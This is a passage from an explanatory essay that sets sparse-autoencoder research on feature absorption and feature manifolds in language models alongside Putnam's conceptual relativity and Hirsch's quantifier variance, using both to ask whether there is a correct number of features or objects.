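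Chanin and colleagues measured the rate of absorption by counting tokens where the probe is right, all the letter's main latents are off, and one other latent is clearly responsible for the model's answer. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the blogger kubadvorak repeated the first-letter test on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. The rate was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445.

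These rates are probably too low, because the original measure misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the first-letter information to another token. Karvonen and colleagues extended the measure to cover these cases. But nearly all the evidence comes from spelling, and the rates could differ for other kinds of features.

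The opposite can also happen, when one general latent replaces several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this lowers the loss. They call it absorption too, but distinguish it from the effect that Chanin and colleagues found. In their model, each member of a family, such as "apple" in the family "fruit", has a direction v + αr. The shared part v has length 1, r is specific to the member and also has length 1, and α sets how much the members differ. Suppose k members are present at once:

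- With one latent per member, the error is zero and the penalty is λk.
- With a single latent for v, the error is α²k and the penalty is λ.

The single latent is cheaper when λ is above a threshold:

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

If α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and about 0.31 for five. With only one member present, the general latent never gives a lower loss, so the result applies only where several members of a family occur in the same activation vector. The formula compares two extreme dictionaries, but a trained SAE can mix general and specific latents. In tests on artificial data, trained SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

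The evidence from a real model, Pythia 160M, is less direct. The arrangement of latents for families of related words varied as the theory predicted, even for families the researchers set aside for the final test. However, they designed this measure of arrangement only after their original measure turned out to depend mostly on family size. If the theory is right, the number of latents for a family depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses, and partly on dictionary size.

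### Continuous features

Some features may not be single directions. A feature manifold is a feature that varies continuously over a curve or surface. Months are a good example because they form a cycle, with December followed by January. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found that the language model Mistral-7B arranges the months in one ring and the days of the week in another. Moving an activation vector around one of these rings changed which month or day the model predicted, so the model uses the arrangement.

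The number of latents needed to cover a ring depends on how many can be active at once. Suppose the feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE has n evenly spaced directions but can use only one at a time. The worst case is a point halfway between two neighboring directions, at an angle of π/n from each. The closest the SAE can get is by scaling either direction, which leaves an error of sin(π/n).

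| Number of directions | Worst error |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 0.13 |
| 315 | 0.01 |

Halving a small error takes about twice as many directions, and no finite number brings it to zero. The number we need therefore grows without limit as we demand more accuracy, although the circle stays the same.

If two directions can be active at once, three directions 120° apart are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly, because every point lies on or between two of them and is a weighted sum of those two. Four directions (right, left, up and down) also work and make the arithmetic simpler. For example, the point (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 of "right" plus 0.8 of "up". Two directions would be enough if scores could be negative, but an SAE's scores can't be. So the same circle needs three directions or an unlimited number, depending on how many can be active at once.

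Even when two latents can be active, the L1 penalty favours having more than four. With four, the scores for a point halfway between "right" and "up" add up to 1.41. With eight evenly spaced latents, the two nearest can still rebuild any point exactly, and their scores add up to at most 1.08. With 24, the maximum is 1.01, so each extra latent soon lowers the penalty only slightly.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes on points from a circle. As they added latents, each one covered a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly. The loss could keep falling until the SAE had dozens of latents.

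Dalili and Mahdavi proved a general version of the one-at-a-time result. Take a feature that fills at least a small region of a d-dimensional space, with vectors of length t, and an SAE that can use at most k latents for it at once. If k is less than d, the number of directions N needed to keep every error below ε is at least:

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

Here the constant C does not depend on ε. With one active latent (k = 1), the exponent is d − 1, so the number of directions grows exponentially with the feature's dimension. Halving the error doubles the minimum number of directions for a two-dimensional feature, as with the circle, but multiplies it by 512 for a ten-dimensional one. Once k reaches d, a smaller error no longer requires more directions, because d directions at right angles can rebuild the feature exactly (or d + 1 evenly spaced ones, if scores can't be negative).

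The change can be sudden. In an experiment with artificial features, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the latents that accounted for 90% of the representation of a 16-dimensional feature. With an L0 of 64, there were about 32, or two per dimension. When they lowered L0 to 32, there were about 647. Four-dimensional features needed about eight latents in both cases. Real SAEs often have an L0 between 30 and 100, but all the features present on a token share those active latents, so a feature with many dimensions might not get enough of them.

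They also proved that the L1 penalty favours extra directions even when the SAE already has enough directions to rebuild the feature exactly. Because the penalty lowers the scores, the reconstruction falls slightly short along each of the feature's dimensions. A new latent pointing between the existing ones can make up several of these shortfalls at once, which reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The proof assumes the best possible scores for every input, which a real encoder may not be able to produce, and it doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

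In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 latents of an ordinary SAE that responded to the names of months. The 12 most important accounted for only 28% of the total activity, so the SAE had spread the months over many latents. They then trained a different kind of SAE, in which small groups of latents switch on together and each group can represent a feature with several dimensions. One group contained all twelve months, arranged in a ring in calendar order.

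Counting groups gives a smaller number, but it still depends on how many groups the researcher chooses to have and how many directions the researcher puts in each. A similar SAE for GPT-2 had 4,096 groups of six directions. One group responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region. It is unclear whether to count that group as one feature or four.

### Do manifolds use up the dictionary?

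If SAEs cover common manifolds with ever more latents, they may have few left for rare features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this by assuming that training divides an SAE's N latents among features to minimise the total loss. Common features matter more because they contribute to the loss more often.

Two numbers determine the outcome. The first, α, measures how quickly features become rarer: the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α). The other, β, measures how quickly extra latents reduce the loss on a manifold, which is proportional to 1/n^β when the manifold has n latents. There are two cases:

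- If β is greater than α, a manifold soon has all the latents it can use. The number of features the SAE finds then grows in proportion to N.
- If β is less than α, it pays to keep adding latents to common manifolds. The number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single manifold was the most common feature and all the others were simple directions. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of its latents were used to represent the manifold. If real SAEs behaved this way, their dictionaries would be much larger than the number of features they found.

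Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether SAEs fall into the wasteful case. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured β at about 0.05. Their most speculative estimates of α, based on how language models improve with size, were 0.07 and 0.34. Both are above 0.05, which would put SAEs in that case.

But these spheres were unrealistic, because every point was the same distance from the centre. Features in real networks also vary in strength, and when the researchers added such variation, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. This is probably because each latent has a fixed firing threshold. A latent that covers a narrow arc when the feature is weak covers a wider one when it is strong, so neighbouring latents overlap and lose the advantage of narrow arcs.

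Real SAEs show little sign of wasteful covering either. If many latents covered one small manifold, their directions would be almost identical. Few latents had such close neighbours in the *Gemma Scope* SAEs that Michaud and colleagues checked. In one SAE, they found that one latent in each pair with a cosine similarity above 0.97 was dead. An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had many more near-identical latents, but these could simply be duplicates.

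Manifolds may still affect how fast reconstruction improves. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) studied 844 *Gemma Scope* SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they estimated the shape of the region the activation vectors occupy, including its intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways a vector can vary locally) and its curvature. These properties predicted how quickly reconstruction error fell with dictionary size better than the layer's position in the network did.

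To separate the two effects, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds. Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. The results for Gemma are less certain, because most layers had SAEs of only two sizes and the shape of a whole layer's activity is not the shape of any one feature. Even so, the error may fall because the SAE is fitting a curved surface more closely with more flat pieces, rather than discovering new features.

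### Three hypotheses about the true features

Each of these mechanisms fits some views of the "true features" better than others.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the true features are the most finely split ones. Their best argument concerns the many latents for "the" in different contexts. If a network represented "the" and "physics" only separately, its predictions for the next word would simply add a preference for words that follow "the" to a preference for words common in physics. To predict more precisely which nouns follow "the" in physics, it needs a separate representation of the combination. A latent for "the" in physics could therefore match something the network really uses, even though we can describe it as a combination. If this view is right, there is a correct number of features, and it could exceed the size of any dictionary so far.

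A rival view is that the true features are simpler atoms, and that most of the finely split latents are composites of them. Composition and absorption support this view because they show how an SAE can produce specific latents from a few simple features. The meta-SAE results also fit it, although they leave much of each latent unexplained. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their L1 penalty might have favoured composites, in which case a better training method could recover the simpler parts. There would still be a correct number of features, but it could be much smaller than the number of latents in the largest dictionaries. Each view could also be right about some latents, since a network might have a dedicated representation for "the" in physics and none for blue squares.

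The third possibility is that there is no discrete set of true features. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that some manifolds have no unique description as a finite number of one-dimensional features, and suggested that this might be why splitting continues. A circle, for example, can be divided into any number of arcs, and no number is the correct one. If many features are like this, there is no correct number of directions for a dictionary to find.

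There might still be a correct number of manifolds, with the ring of months counting as one. But the distinction between a manifold and a group of separate features is not always clear. Bricken and colleagues noted that several features that tend to occur together can be understood as a single manifold. The same activation vectors could then contain several features or only one, depending on the description.

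## Putnam's argument that the number of objects depends on a conceptual scheme

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) argued that two correct descriptions of the same situation can differ over how many things it contains. He set out the argument in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987) and the essay *Truth and Convention* (1987), and he defended versions of it for the rest of his career. He was arguing against a view he called metaphysical realism. *Putnam, Languages and Worlds* (Raatikainen, 2001) describes this as the view that the world has a built-in structure and that exactly one description of it is both true and complete.

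### Three objects or seven

In the early 1950s Putnam worked on inductive logic with the logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap, who often used tiny imaginary worlds as examples. Putnam took one of these worlds and compared Carnap's description of it with that of a "Polish logician" modelled on Stanisław Leśniewski. Leśniewski founded mereology, the formal theory of parts and wholes. Standard mereology holds that any objects, however scattered, make up an object called their mereological sum. One of Putnam's examples is the sum of his nose and the Eiffel Tower.

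The argument runs as follows:

1. Imagine a world with three individuals, x₁, x₂ and x₃. None of them has parts, and none overlaps another.
2. Carnap uses "object" only for the individuals, so he counts three objects.
3. The Polish logician holds that the individuals also have sums, and that sums are objects, so he counts seven.
4. Each count is correct given its own way of using "object" and "exist", and the world does not force us to use these words in one way or the other.
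5. To show that one count is really the right one, we would have to list the world's objects without first adopting either way of using the words, and we can't.
6. So "How many objects are there?" has an answer once we have chosen a conceptual scheme, and no answer before that.

In Putnam's argument, a conceptual scheme is a way of using basic words such as "object" and "exist". He often called it a language.

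The Polish logician's seven objects are:

x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃, x₁ + x₂ + x₃

For n individuals, the Polish logician counts 2ⁿ − 1 objects. Each individual is either in a given sum or not, so three individuals give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and one of these contains nothing, leaving seven. With ten individuals, Carnap would count 10 objects and the Polish logician 1,023. Putnam adds that some logicians also accept a "null object", which is part of everything, and they would count eight objects in the three-individual world.

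The count of exactly seven depends on two disputable principles, which Rosen and Dorr (2000) state in *Composition as a Fiction*: unrestricted composition, on which any things compose at least one object, and uniqueness, on which they compose at most one. In Rosen and Dorr's version of the example, two of three particles stick together and behave as a unit. Someone relying on common sense would probably count four objects, the three particles and one molecule. One of the two philosophers preferred "at least eight", because he distinguished the molecule from the mere sum of its particles. If the particles had never joined, the sum would still have existed but the molecule would not.

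Rosen and Dorr also argue that no experiment could show which count is correct. Someone who counts three objects and someone who counts seven expect the same result whenever they push, weigh or photograph the particles. This supports the fourth step of Putnam's argument but doesn't establish it, because two theories can predict all the same observations even if one of them is false.

Putnam thought that once we have chosen a scheme, the facts determine the answer. In a passage from *The Many Faces of Realism* that Raatikainen quotes, he wrote, "There are 'external facts', and we can say what they are." If we speak as Carnap does, the answer is three, and anyone who says four has miscounted. Putnam denied only that we can say what the facts are without using some scheme. For this reason, he did not regard his example as support for cultural relativism.

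### How a realist might reply

A realist might compare the world to dough that Carnap and the Polish logician cut with different cookie cutters, getting different numbers of pieces from the same dough. In *Truth and Convention*, Putnam asked what the parts of this dough are. A realist who lists all seven has given the Polish logician's answer, and one who lists only three has given Carnap's. The realist therefore can't say what the dough contains without choosing a scheme, although the dough was supposed to be what exists before anyone chooses one.

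The dough picture therefore isn't neutral, but a realist doesn't need it to be. She can say that the Polish logician is right and that Carnap has left some objects out. Rosen and Dorr describe how a believer in sums could explain the omission. Suppose a two-pound cannonball and a feather are on a table, and someone asks how many objects there weigh more than a pound. The natural answer is one. A believer in sums would say that this answer ignores the top two-thirds of the ball, the bottom two-thirds, the ball together with the feather, and countless others, because in ordinary conversation we count only things that hold together and stand out from their surroundings. On this view, there are seven objects in all, and Carnap's three is a correct count of some of them.

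Putnam had another example that is harder to treat this way. Leibniz thought the points in a plane are parts of it, while Kant thought they are only limits. If points are limits, we can define each one as a set of spheres that shrink towards a location. A point is then an abstract set in one description and a concrete part of space in the other. We can't explain this difference by saying that one description leaves out some of the other's objects. Putnam wrote that even God, asked whether points really exist or are mere limits, would say "I don't know", because the question goes beyond what makes sense.

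A realist can also side with Carnap's count and deny that there are any sums. Putnam gave this view to an invented philosopher, Professor Antipode. Suppose x₁ is red and x₂ is black, and consider two sentences:

- "There is an object which is partly red and partly black."
- "There is an object which is red and an object which is black."

The Polish logician accepts both sentences, since x₁ + x₂ is partly red and partly black. Antipode accepts only that there is a red object and a black object. But a sum is partly red only if it contains a red individual, and partly black only if it contains a black one. So when the Polish logician says that there is an object of both colours, Antipode can take this as short for saying that there is a red object and a black object. He can then follow a suggestion by the philosopher W. V. Quine and call talk of sums a useful make-believe, because we can say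 everything we want to say without sums and so have no reason to believe in them.

Putnam replied that we can't always use translation to decide which objects to do without. Sometimes we can eliminate either of two kinds of object in favour of the other, and wanting to assume as few objects as possible is then no reason to keep one kind rather than the other. He sided with Carnap, who would have said that we are choosing between languages, each more convenient for some purposes.

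The three-individual world is a poor example of this two-way elimination, however. Translating the Polish logician's sentences into Carnap's language removes the sums, but translating in the other direction keeps the individuals, as objects without parts. Anyone who wants to assume as few objects as possible therefore has a reason to prefer Carnap's description. Putnam could answer that this is a reason to choose a language, not evidence about what exists, but a realist who thinks simpler theories are more likely to be true would not accept that.

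### Conceptual relativity and conceptual pluralism

*Truth and Convention* begins with a different pair of descriptions, an everyday one in terms of ordinary objects and a scientific one in terms of particles and their sums. Putnam used the three-individual world to illustrate his claims about this pair. In *Ethics without Ontology* (2004), he distinguished the two kinds of case, calling the first conceptual pluralism and the kind illustrated by the three-individual world conceptual relativity. Marvan (2016) explains the distinction in *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics*.

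Conceptual pluralism concerns descriptions that serve different interests. We can describe a room by listing its chairs and tables, or by giving the state of its particles, and both descriptions can be true at once. But we can't translate talk of chairs into physics, even though chairs consist of particles, and nobody knows how to even begin translating between physics and literary criticism. When one person counts four chairs and another counts trillions of particles, they are counting different kinds of things, so their answers don't conflict.

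Conceptual relativity concerns descriptions that seem to conflict but are equivalent. Combining "there are exactly three objects" and "there are exactly seven objects" into one description would produce a contradiction. But someone who counts three objects and someone who counts seven can each translate whatever the other says, so Putnam held that the conflict is only apparent.

This means that it isn't enough, for conceptual relativity, that two descriptions are both useful or both about the same thing. According to Marvan, Putnam required equivalence in two respects:

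- **Form.** The two theories must be mutually relatively interpretable. A theory is relatively interpretable in another if we can define its terms in the other's language so that all its theorems become theorems of the other theory. For mutual interpretability, this has to work in both directions.
- **Content.** The two theories must describe the same state of affairs and be equally good at predicting and explaining it.

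The formal condition alone would be too weak. Putnam pointed out that a system of axioms for genetics and one for number theory might be interpretable in each other, even though they are about different subjects.

The condition on content is difficult to check. If we could describe the shared state of affairs in neutral terms, we would have the uncut dough after all, and could ask how many objects it contains. If we can't, it is unclear how we know that the state of affairs is shared. Marvan answers that we just grasp that Carnap and the Polish logician are talking about the same world. This is plausible for Putnam's imaginary world, because he introduced it as one world and told us everything about it. The answer is less helpful when nobody has stipulated that the two descriptions concern the same facts.

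### Formal results on equivalence

Logicians have shown that the formal condition holds for worlds like Putnam's. We can easily translate Carnap into the Polish logician's language by replacing each "object" with "atom", which means an object with no parts other than itself. "There are exactly three objects" becomes "there are exactly three atoms", which the Polish logician accepts.

The other direction is harder, since Carnap has only three objects with which to represent seven. Jared Warren proved in 2015 that it can be done if the person who denies sums can use plurals. His proof relates a theory on which there are no composite objects, but which allows plural talk, to atomistic mereology, in which everything is ultimately a sum of atoms. The idea is to replace talk of one sum with talk of several individuals:

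| The Polish logician's language | Plural language without sums |
|---|---|
| There is an object | There are one or more things |
| This object is part of that one | These things are all among those |
| This object is an atom | There is just one of these things |
| There are seven objects | There are seven ways to select one or more things |

The Polish logician's most controversial principle is that any two objects have a sum. The translation turns this into, roughly, "given these things and those things, there are the things that are among either", which hardly anyone would deny. But this result depends on how we understand plurals. If "some things" actually refers to a single group, the plural language already contains something very like sums, and it isn't surprising that we can translate between the two languages.

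Mutual interpretability is also a weaker standard of equivalence than one might expect. It requires a translation in each direction, but translating a sentence into the other language and back doesn't have to produce a sentence equivalent to the original. Halvorson (2016), in *Quantifier variance without collapse*, argues that the theories of Carnap and the Polish logician satisfy a stricter standard called Morita equivalence. Two theories are Morita equivalent if we can extend each one, using only definitions, until they are logically the same theory. The definitions may introduce new kinds of things, as long as we construct these from the old ones.

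Halvorson's construction starts from pairs of individuals, which Carnap can already talk about by saying "there is an x and there is a y". Three individuals form six ordered pairs of different individuals. If we treat pairs that differ only in order, such as (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₁), as the same, three are left, one for each sum of two individuals. The six ordered triples of different individuals likewise reduce to one, which stands for x₁ + x₂ + x₃. With the original individuals, this makes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 objects. Carnap can then define "part" for these seven, and his extended theory is logically equivalent to the Polish logician's.

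According to Halvorson, Carnap has only made explicit something his theory already contained, without adopting any new assumptions about what exists. Halvorson concludes that equivalent theories can differ in how many individuals they have, so there may be no definite number of things that someone who accepts a theory is committed to. Seven is no more final than three, because the Polish logician could extend his own theory in the same way and reach a higher number.

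A realist could object to using Morita equivalence as the standard. Under an older and stricter standard, definitional equivalence, we may add new words but not new kinds of things, so a theory with exactly three objects can't be equivalent to one with exactly seven. Morita equivalence allows us to treat a pair of objects as a further object, and whether we should do so is more or less what the realist and Putnam disagree about. The proof therefore supports Putnam only if we accept Morita equivalence, and his side needs an independent reason to accept it.

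Geometry provides an example. We can build Euclidean geometry from points or from lines, and most people would regard these as two versions of the same geometry. The only geometrical dispute in *Truth and Convention* is whether points are parts or limits, but Putnam and the philosopher Nelson Goodman also appealed to the choice between points and lines. Barrett and Halvorson proved in *From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity* (2016) that the two versions are equivalent in a precise sense. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) says that giving this verdict is a point in favour of Morita equivalence.

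Points and lines can each be defined in terms of the other. Two points determine a line, so someone who starts with points can define a line as a pair of different points, counting two pairs as the same line when all their points are collinear. Two crossing lines determine a point, so someone who starts with lines can define a point as a pair of crossing lines, counting two pairs as the same point when all their lines meet in one place.

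The Euclidean plane has infinitely many points and lines, so we need a finite geometry to see a difference in number. One of the smallest has four points and six lines, with one line through each pair of points. Someone who takes only points to be basic objects would count four, and someone who takes only lines to be basic would count six. Neither list includes the other, so a realist can't say that one of them has left out some of the other's objects, as she could with Carnap. Neither starting point is clearly more economical either, so geometry supports conceptual relativity better than sums do.

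In his last writings Putnam preferred an example from physics. Marvan describes how, in certain models, physicists can rewrite a theory of fermions as an equivalent theory of bosons, and the other way round. Any number of photons, which are bosons, can be in the same quantum state, but two fermions of the same kind never can. Putnam concluded that in these cases both kinds of particle are artefacts of the way we represent the system. Here too, neither description extends the other. Marvan is less sure that both describe the same part of reality, because bosons and fermions behave so differently and the equations alone don't settle the matter.

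A proof of formal equivalence may also leave a real disagreement in place. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* warns that two theories can be judged equivalent even though they contradict each other as people actually interpret them. For example, Antipode can follow every step of the translation and still insist, against the Polish logician, that there are no sums. Barrett and Halvorson argue that their result about geometry does not undermine metaphysical realism. The proofs show that nothing formal prevents us from treating the two descriptions as equivalent, but they don't show that the descriptions state the same facts.

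### Van Inwagen's charge that the argument is unintelligible

In "The Number of Things" (2002), the metaphysician Peter van Inwagen concluded that Putnam's argument makes no sense. According to Rosen and Dorr, he thinks that several things compose a further object only when their activity constitutes the life of an organism. He would therefore agree with Carnap's count for three lifeless particles, but he thinks the count is simply correct, not correct relative to a scheme.

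Marvan reports that, among other complaints, van Inwagen found it incredible that what exists could be even partly a matter of convention. We can't create a golden mountain by agreeing that there is one, and in his view we can't create sums that way either.

The complaint is stronger in logical notation, where we can state a count without the word "object". "There are exactly three" means that there is an x, a y and a z, all different, and that everything is identical to one of them. If x₁ + x₂ exists, it is not identical to x₁, x₂ or x₃, so Carnap is wrong; if it doesn't exist, the Polish logician is wrong. There seems to be no third possibility, and no noun whose use we could adjust to make both of them right.

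Raatikainen makes a similar objection to Putnam's suggestion that we could get seven objects by choosing the Polish logician's language. A language can have a word for "part" without implying that sums exist. To get seven objects, we also need the postulate that any two objects have a sum, and Antipode can deny this postulate in the same language. Raatikainen concludes that Putnam confused languages with theories. The choice between Carnap and the Polish logician would then be a choice between two claims about the world, and our choosing one wouldn't make it true.

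The best reply concedes that Putnam should not have said that vocabulary alone determines the number of objects. The two schemes differ in how people use "there is" and "everything", and the postulate about sums partly fixes the Polish logician's use. Logical notation doesn't avoid this difference, because it uses the same two expressions. When the Polish logician says "there is something partly red and partly black", he counts the sentence as true whenever there is a red individual and a black one. We can understand and apply this rule without any view about whether sums exist, so the argument is at least intelligible, even if its conclusion is false.

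The translation also explains why sums are unlike the golden mountain. If we agreed to say that there is a golden mountain in Norway, people would go there to mine it and find nothing. No plausible translation turns "there is a golden mountain" into something we already believe. By contrast, someone who starts to speak of sums doesn't change any of her expectations. Rosen and Dorr similarly contrast a person who claims that an invisible imp is sitting on the cannonball with one who points out the sum of the cannonball and the feather. We think the first is deluded, but we might say to the second, "Well, if you count that as a thing".

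Van Inwagen could accept all this and still object that if the Polish logician uses "there is" by a special rule, he isn't talking about what there is in the ordinary sense, and in that sense there are still either three objects or seven. The intelligible version of Putnam's argument seems to make the disagreement merely verbal.

### Do they mean different things by "object"?

Suppose someone with two siblings and seven cousins uses "sibling" to include cousins and says that she has nine siblings. She is using the word in a different sense, so her claim doesn't conflict with ours that she has two, and it doesn't show that the number of siblings depends on a conceptual scheme. Perhaps Carnap and the Polish logician likewise use "object" in different senses. If so, a realist can accept that there are three objects in Carnap's sense and seven in the Polish logician's.

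Putnam usually responded that the two parties use "object" differently, but that the word has the same meaning for both. Marvan explains that Putnam compared it to "coffee" in "There is too much coffee on the table". The sentence could be about full mugs, a spill, or bags of beans, but a dictionary doesn't need a separate entry for each. Putnam thought that "object" likewise has a core meaning that we can extend in several directions.

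The comparison with coffee is not very convincing. A spill and a row of full mugs are different situations, and one report could describe both without contradiction. Carnap and the Polish logician are supposed to be describing the same situation in ways that we can't combine. The coffee example shows that one word can have several uses, but not that the difference between three and seven objects is more than verbal.

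Putnam gave a stronger response in *Truth and Convention*, where he denied that the notion of meaning is precise enough to settle the matter. He listed several things one could say about the two sentences on red and black objects: they are logically equivalent, they are only mathematically equivalent, they have the same meaning, they are both true but differ in meaning, or one of them is false. He held that there is no fact about which of these is correct.

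He supported this with an argument against the philosopher Donald Davidson. On Davidson's view, as Putnam presents it, a person understands a foreign sentence only if she can say in her own language when it is true, in a way that meets normal standards of translation. Suppose her own language is Carnap's. The closest she can get to the Polish logician's sentence about an object of both colours is "There is a red object and a black object", but no ordinary translator would accept that. On Davidson's view, the Polish logician's language would then be meaningless. Putnam thought that a conclusion about what there is should not follow so easily from a test for good translation. He blamed the assumption that each of us has only one language of our own. If a logician can treat both languages as her own, she understands each directly, without translating.

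The most effective reply to the charge of ambiguity, though, is to accept that the meanings differ and examine how the realist reports the facts. She says there are three individuals, and seven things if we include sums. Antipode would reject this, because he thinks there are no sums to include. By saying there are seven things of any kind, the realist has adopted the Polish logician's use of "there are". To stay neutral, she would have to talk about the sentences instead, and say that "there are seven objects" is true as the Polish logician uses it and false as Carnap uses it. Antipode can agree with that, but it leaves open how many objects there are. The case of the siblings is different because everyone agrees that the cousins exist.

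This reply preserves the claim that the count is relative, but it doesn't show that the facts depend on us. Putnam came to accept this and gave up his earlier idea that objects depend on our schemes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, from 2007 he was willing to call himself a metaphysical realist as long as this didn't commit him to a uniquely correct representation of objects and their properties. Marvan concludes that we choose only how to describe what exists.

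A realist could still insist that one of the two meanings of "there is" fits the world better, so that counting with that meaning gives the real number of objects. According to the strong form of Eli Hirsch's quantifier variance, neither meaning fits better.

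## Quantifier variance and the arguments against it

Quantifiers are expressions such as "there is", "something" and "everything". Putnam was reluctant to say that Carnap and the Polish logician give these words different meanings. Hirsch, who credits Putnam with the basic idea, says that they do. As Eklund explains in *Collapse and the Varieties of Quantifier Variance* (2021), Hirsch named the view "quantifier variance" in papers from the early 2000s, and philosophers have since defended several claims under that name.

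Two imaginary languages, Smallish and Biglish, make the arguments easier to compare. Smallish speakers talk as if no objects ever make up a further object. They count three objects in Putnam's world, and they deny that there are chairs, because a chair would have parts. They say instead that there are particles arranged in the shape of a chair. Biglish speakers talk as if any objects make up a further one. They count seven objects in Putnam's world, and they accept that there are chairs and even an object made up of a nose and the Eiffel Tower. Philosophers who hold the Smallish position are called nihilists, and those who hold the Biglish position, universalists. According to quantifier variance, speakers of both languages can be right.

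### How "there is" can vary in meaning

Hirsch and Warren, in *Quantifier Variance*, base the view on two ideas about language. One is a principle of charity. How people use their sentences determines what the sentences mean, so we shouldn't interpret a community as constantly saying false things for no reason. The best interpretation makes most of what people say come out true, after allowing for mistakes they would correct on reflection. It gives each sentence truth conditions, which are the possible situations in which the sentence is true. A word means whatever it contributes to the truth conditions of the sentences it appears in.

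The other idea is that an expression counts as a quantifier if people reason with it in the right way. For "there is", two rules roughly capture this:

- **Introduction.** From "a is F", infer "there is an F".
- **Elimination.** If a conclusion that doesn't mention a follows from "a is F", with no other assumptions about a, it also follows from "there is an F".

For example, "Rex is a dog" implies "there is a dog". "Rex is a dog" also implies "there is an animal", whoever Rex is, so "there is a dog" implies "there is an animal" too.

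Sud and Manley, in another chapter called *Quantifier Variance*, imagine isolated tribes who resemble English speakers except in which objects they think exist. One tribe speaks Smallish, another speaks Biglish, and each finds its own claims obvious. Both tribes follow the two rules. If "there is" meant the same thing in both languages, at least one tribe would be wrong about nearly everything in plain view, although its members see as well as anyone else. The principle of charity favours an interpretation on which both tribes speak truly and "there is" makes a different contribution in each language. Modest quantifier variance is the claim that many possible languages differ in this way.

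Words such as "chair" can't account for the whole difference in meaning. Sider (2009), in *Ontological Realism*, considers a world that contains exactly two particles. Universalists accept the sentence "there are at least three things" and nihilists reject it. In logical notation, this sentence contains only quantifiers, "and", "not" and the identity sign, so the quantifiers are the only plausible source of a difference in meaning.

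Anyone who explains the difference by saying that the Biglish "there is" ranges over more objects has already sided with Biglish speakers, like the realist who counted seven things "if we include sums". Finn and Bueno (2018), in *Quantifier Variance Dissolved*, add that "there is" works in the same way whatever it ranges over, so a different range wouldn't give it a different meaning. Hirsch and Warren reply that they explain the difference through the truth conditions of whole sentences and never relied on ranges.

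Modest variance is easy to accept. Sider imagines someone whose beliefs are consistent and cover every question, but are mad. If we interpreted every sentence as a report of what this person believes, "there is" would still obey both rules, because he believes everything that follows from his beliefs. Quantifiers can therefore have many meanings, including silly ones. Hirsch and Warren count Sider, their main opponent, as a modest variantist. Sider and Hirsch disagree about whether one meaning is better than the rest.

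An ordinary verbal dispute, such as one over whether cousins are "siblings", ends once both sides distinguish the two senses. But neither universalists nor nihilists accept that "there is a chair", as universalists use it, just means "there are particles arranged in the shape of a chair". Sider calls such translations "hostile". He concedes that their refusal doesn't refute quantifier variance, because people can talk past each other without being able to tell.

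### When two languages are equally good

Hirsch and Warren consider two languages equivalent if every sentence in each has a counterpart in the other that is true in exactly the same possible situations. The counterparts can differ in structure. For example, the Polish logician's sentence about an object that is partly red and partly black corresponds to Carnap's sentence about a red object and a black object.

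Strong quantifier variance adds that equivalent languages are equally good metaphysically. Speakers of two equivalent languages can report the same facts, and what they say is true in their own language. Hirsch and Warren find it hard to see what it could mean for one language to be closer to the truth, though they allow that one may be more practical.

The standard is broad enough to include some strange languages. Hirsch invented a language called Contacti, in which two "objects" that touch exchange all their properties, including their locations and the matter they consist of. Contacti seems to be equivalent to English, so strong variance would make it just as good metaphysically. Hirsch and Warren admit that it's hard to imagine anyone speaking Contacti, and they leave open whether this difficulty reveals a limit on what quantifiers can mean.

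However, not every pair of languages is equivalent. Rossberg (2008), in *On the Logic of Quantifier Variance*, notes that nihilists think there could have been exactly two objects, while universalists think this is impossible because two atoms would compose a third object. The universalist can say "there are exactly two atoms", but Rossberg doubts that a translation is always available. His harder example is "gunk", matter in which every part has smaller parts. Smallish speakers can't replace talk of sums of gunk with talk of its atoms, because gunk has no atoms.

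Sud and Manley describe another possible gap. Suppose some particles form table a. Someone later takes it apart and rebuilds it, and the same particles then form a different table, b. Some philosophers think there is a possible world where the particles form only a, and another where they form only b, although the particles behave identically in both. "Table a exists" would be true in one world and false in the other. A Smallish speaker can talk only about the particles, so she seems unable to distinguish the two worlds. Variantists can reply that nihilists and universalists also mean different things by "possible", but then variantists have to extend their view well beyond "there is".

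Such cases don't refute strong variance, because it covers only equivalent languages. Hirsch and Warren say that if one language is metaphysically special, this can only be because its speakers can express truth conditions that no other language can express. So anyone who uses strong variance to show that two counts are equally good first has to show that the languages in which the counts are stated are equivalent.

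When they are, the remaining question is which language we speak. Hirsch thinks that ordinary English is neither Smallish nor Biglish. English speakers accept that there are turkeys and trout, but they deny that there are "trout-turkeys", each made up of a trout and a turkey. Under the principle of charity, we should interpret them as speaking truly. If that is right, we can settle most debates about which composite objects exist by studying how people talk.

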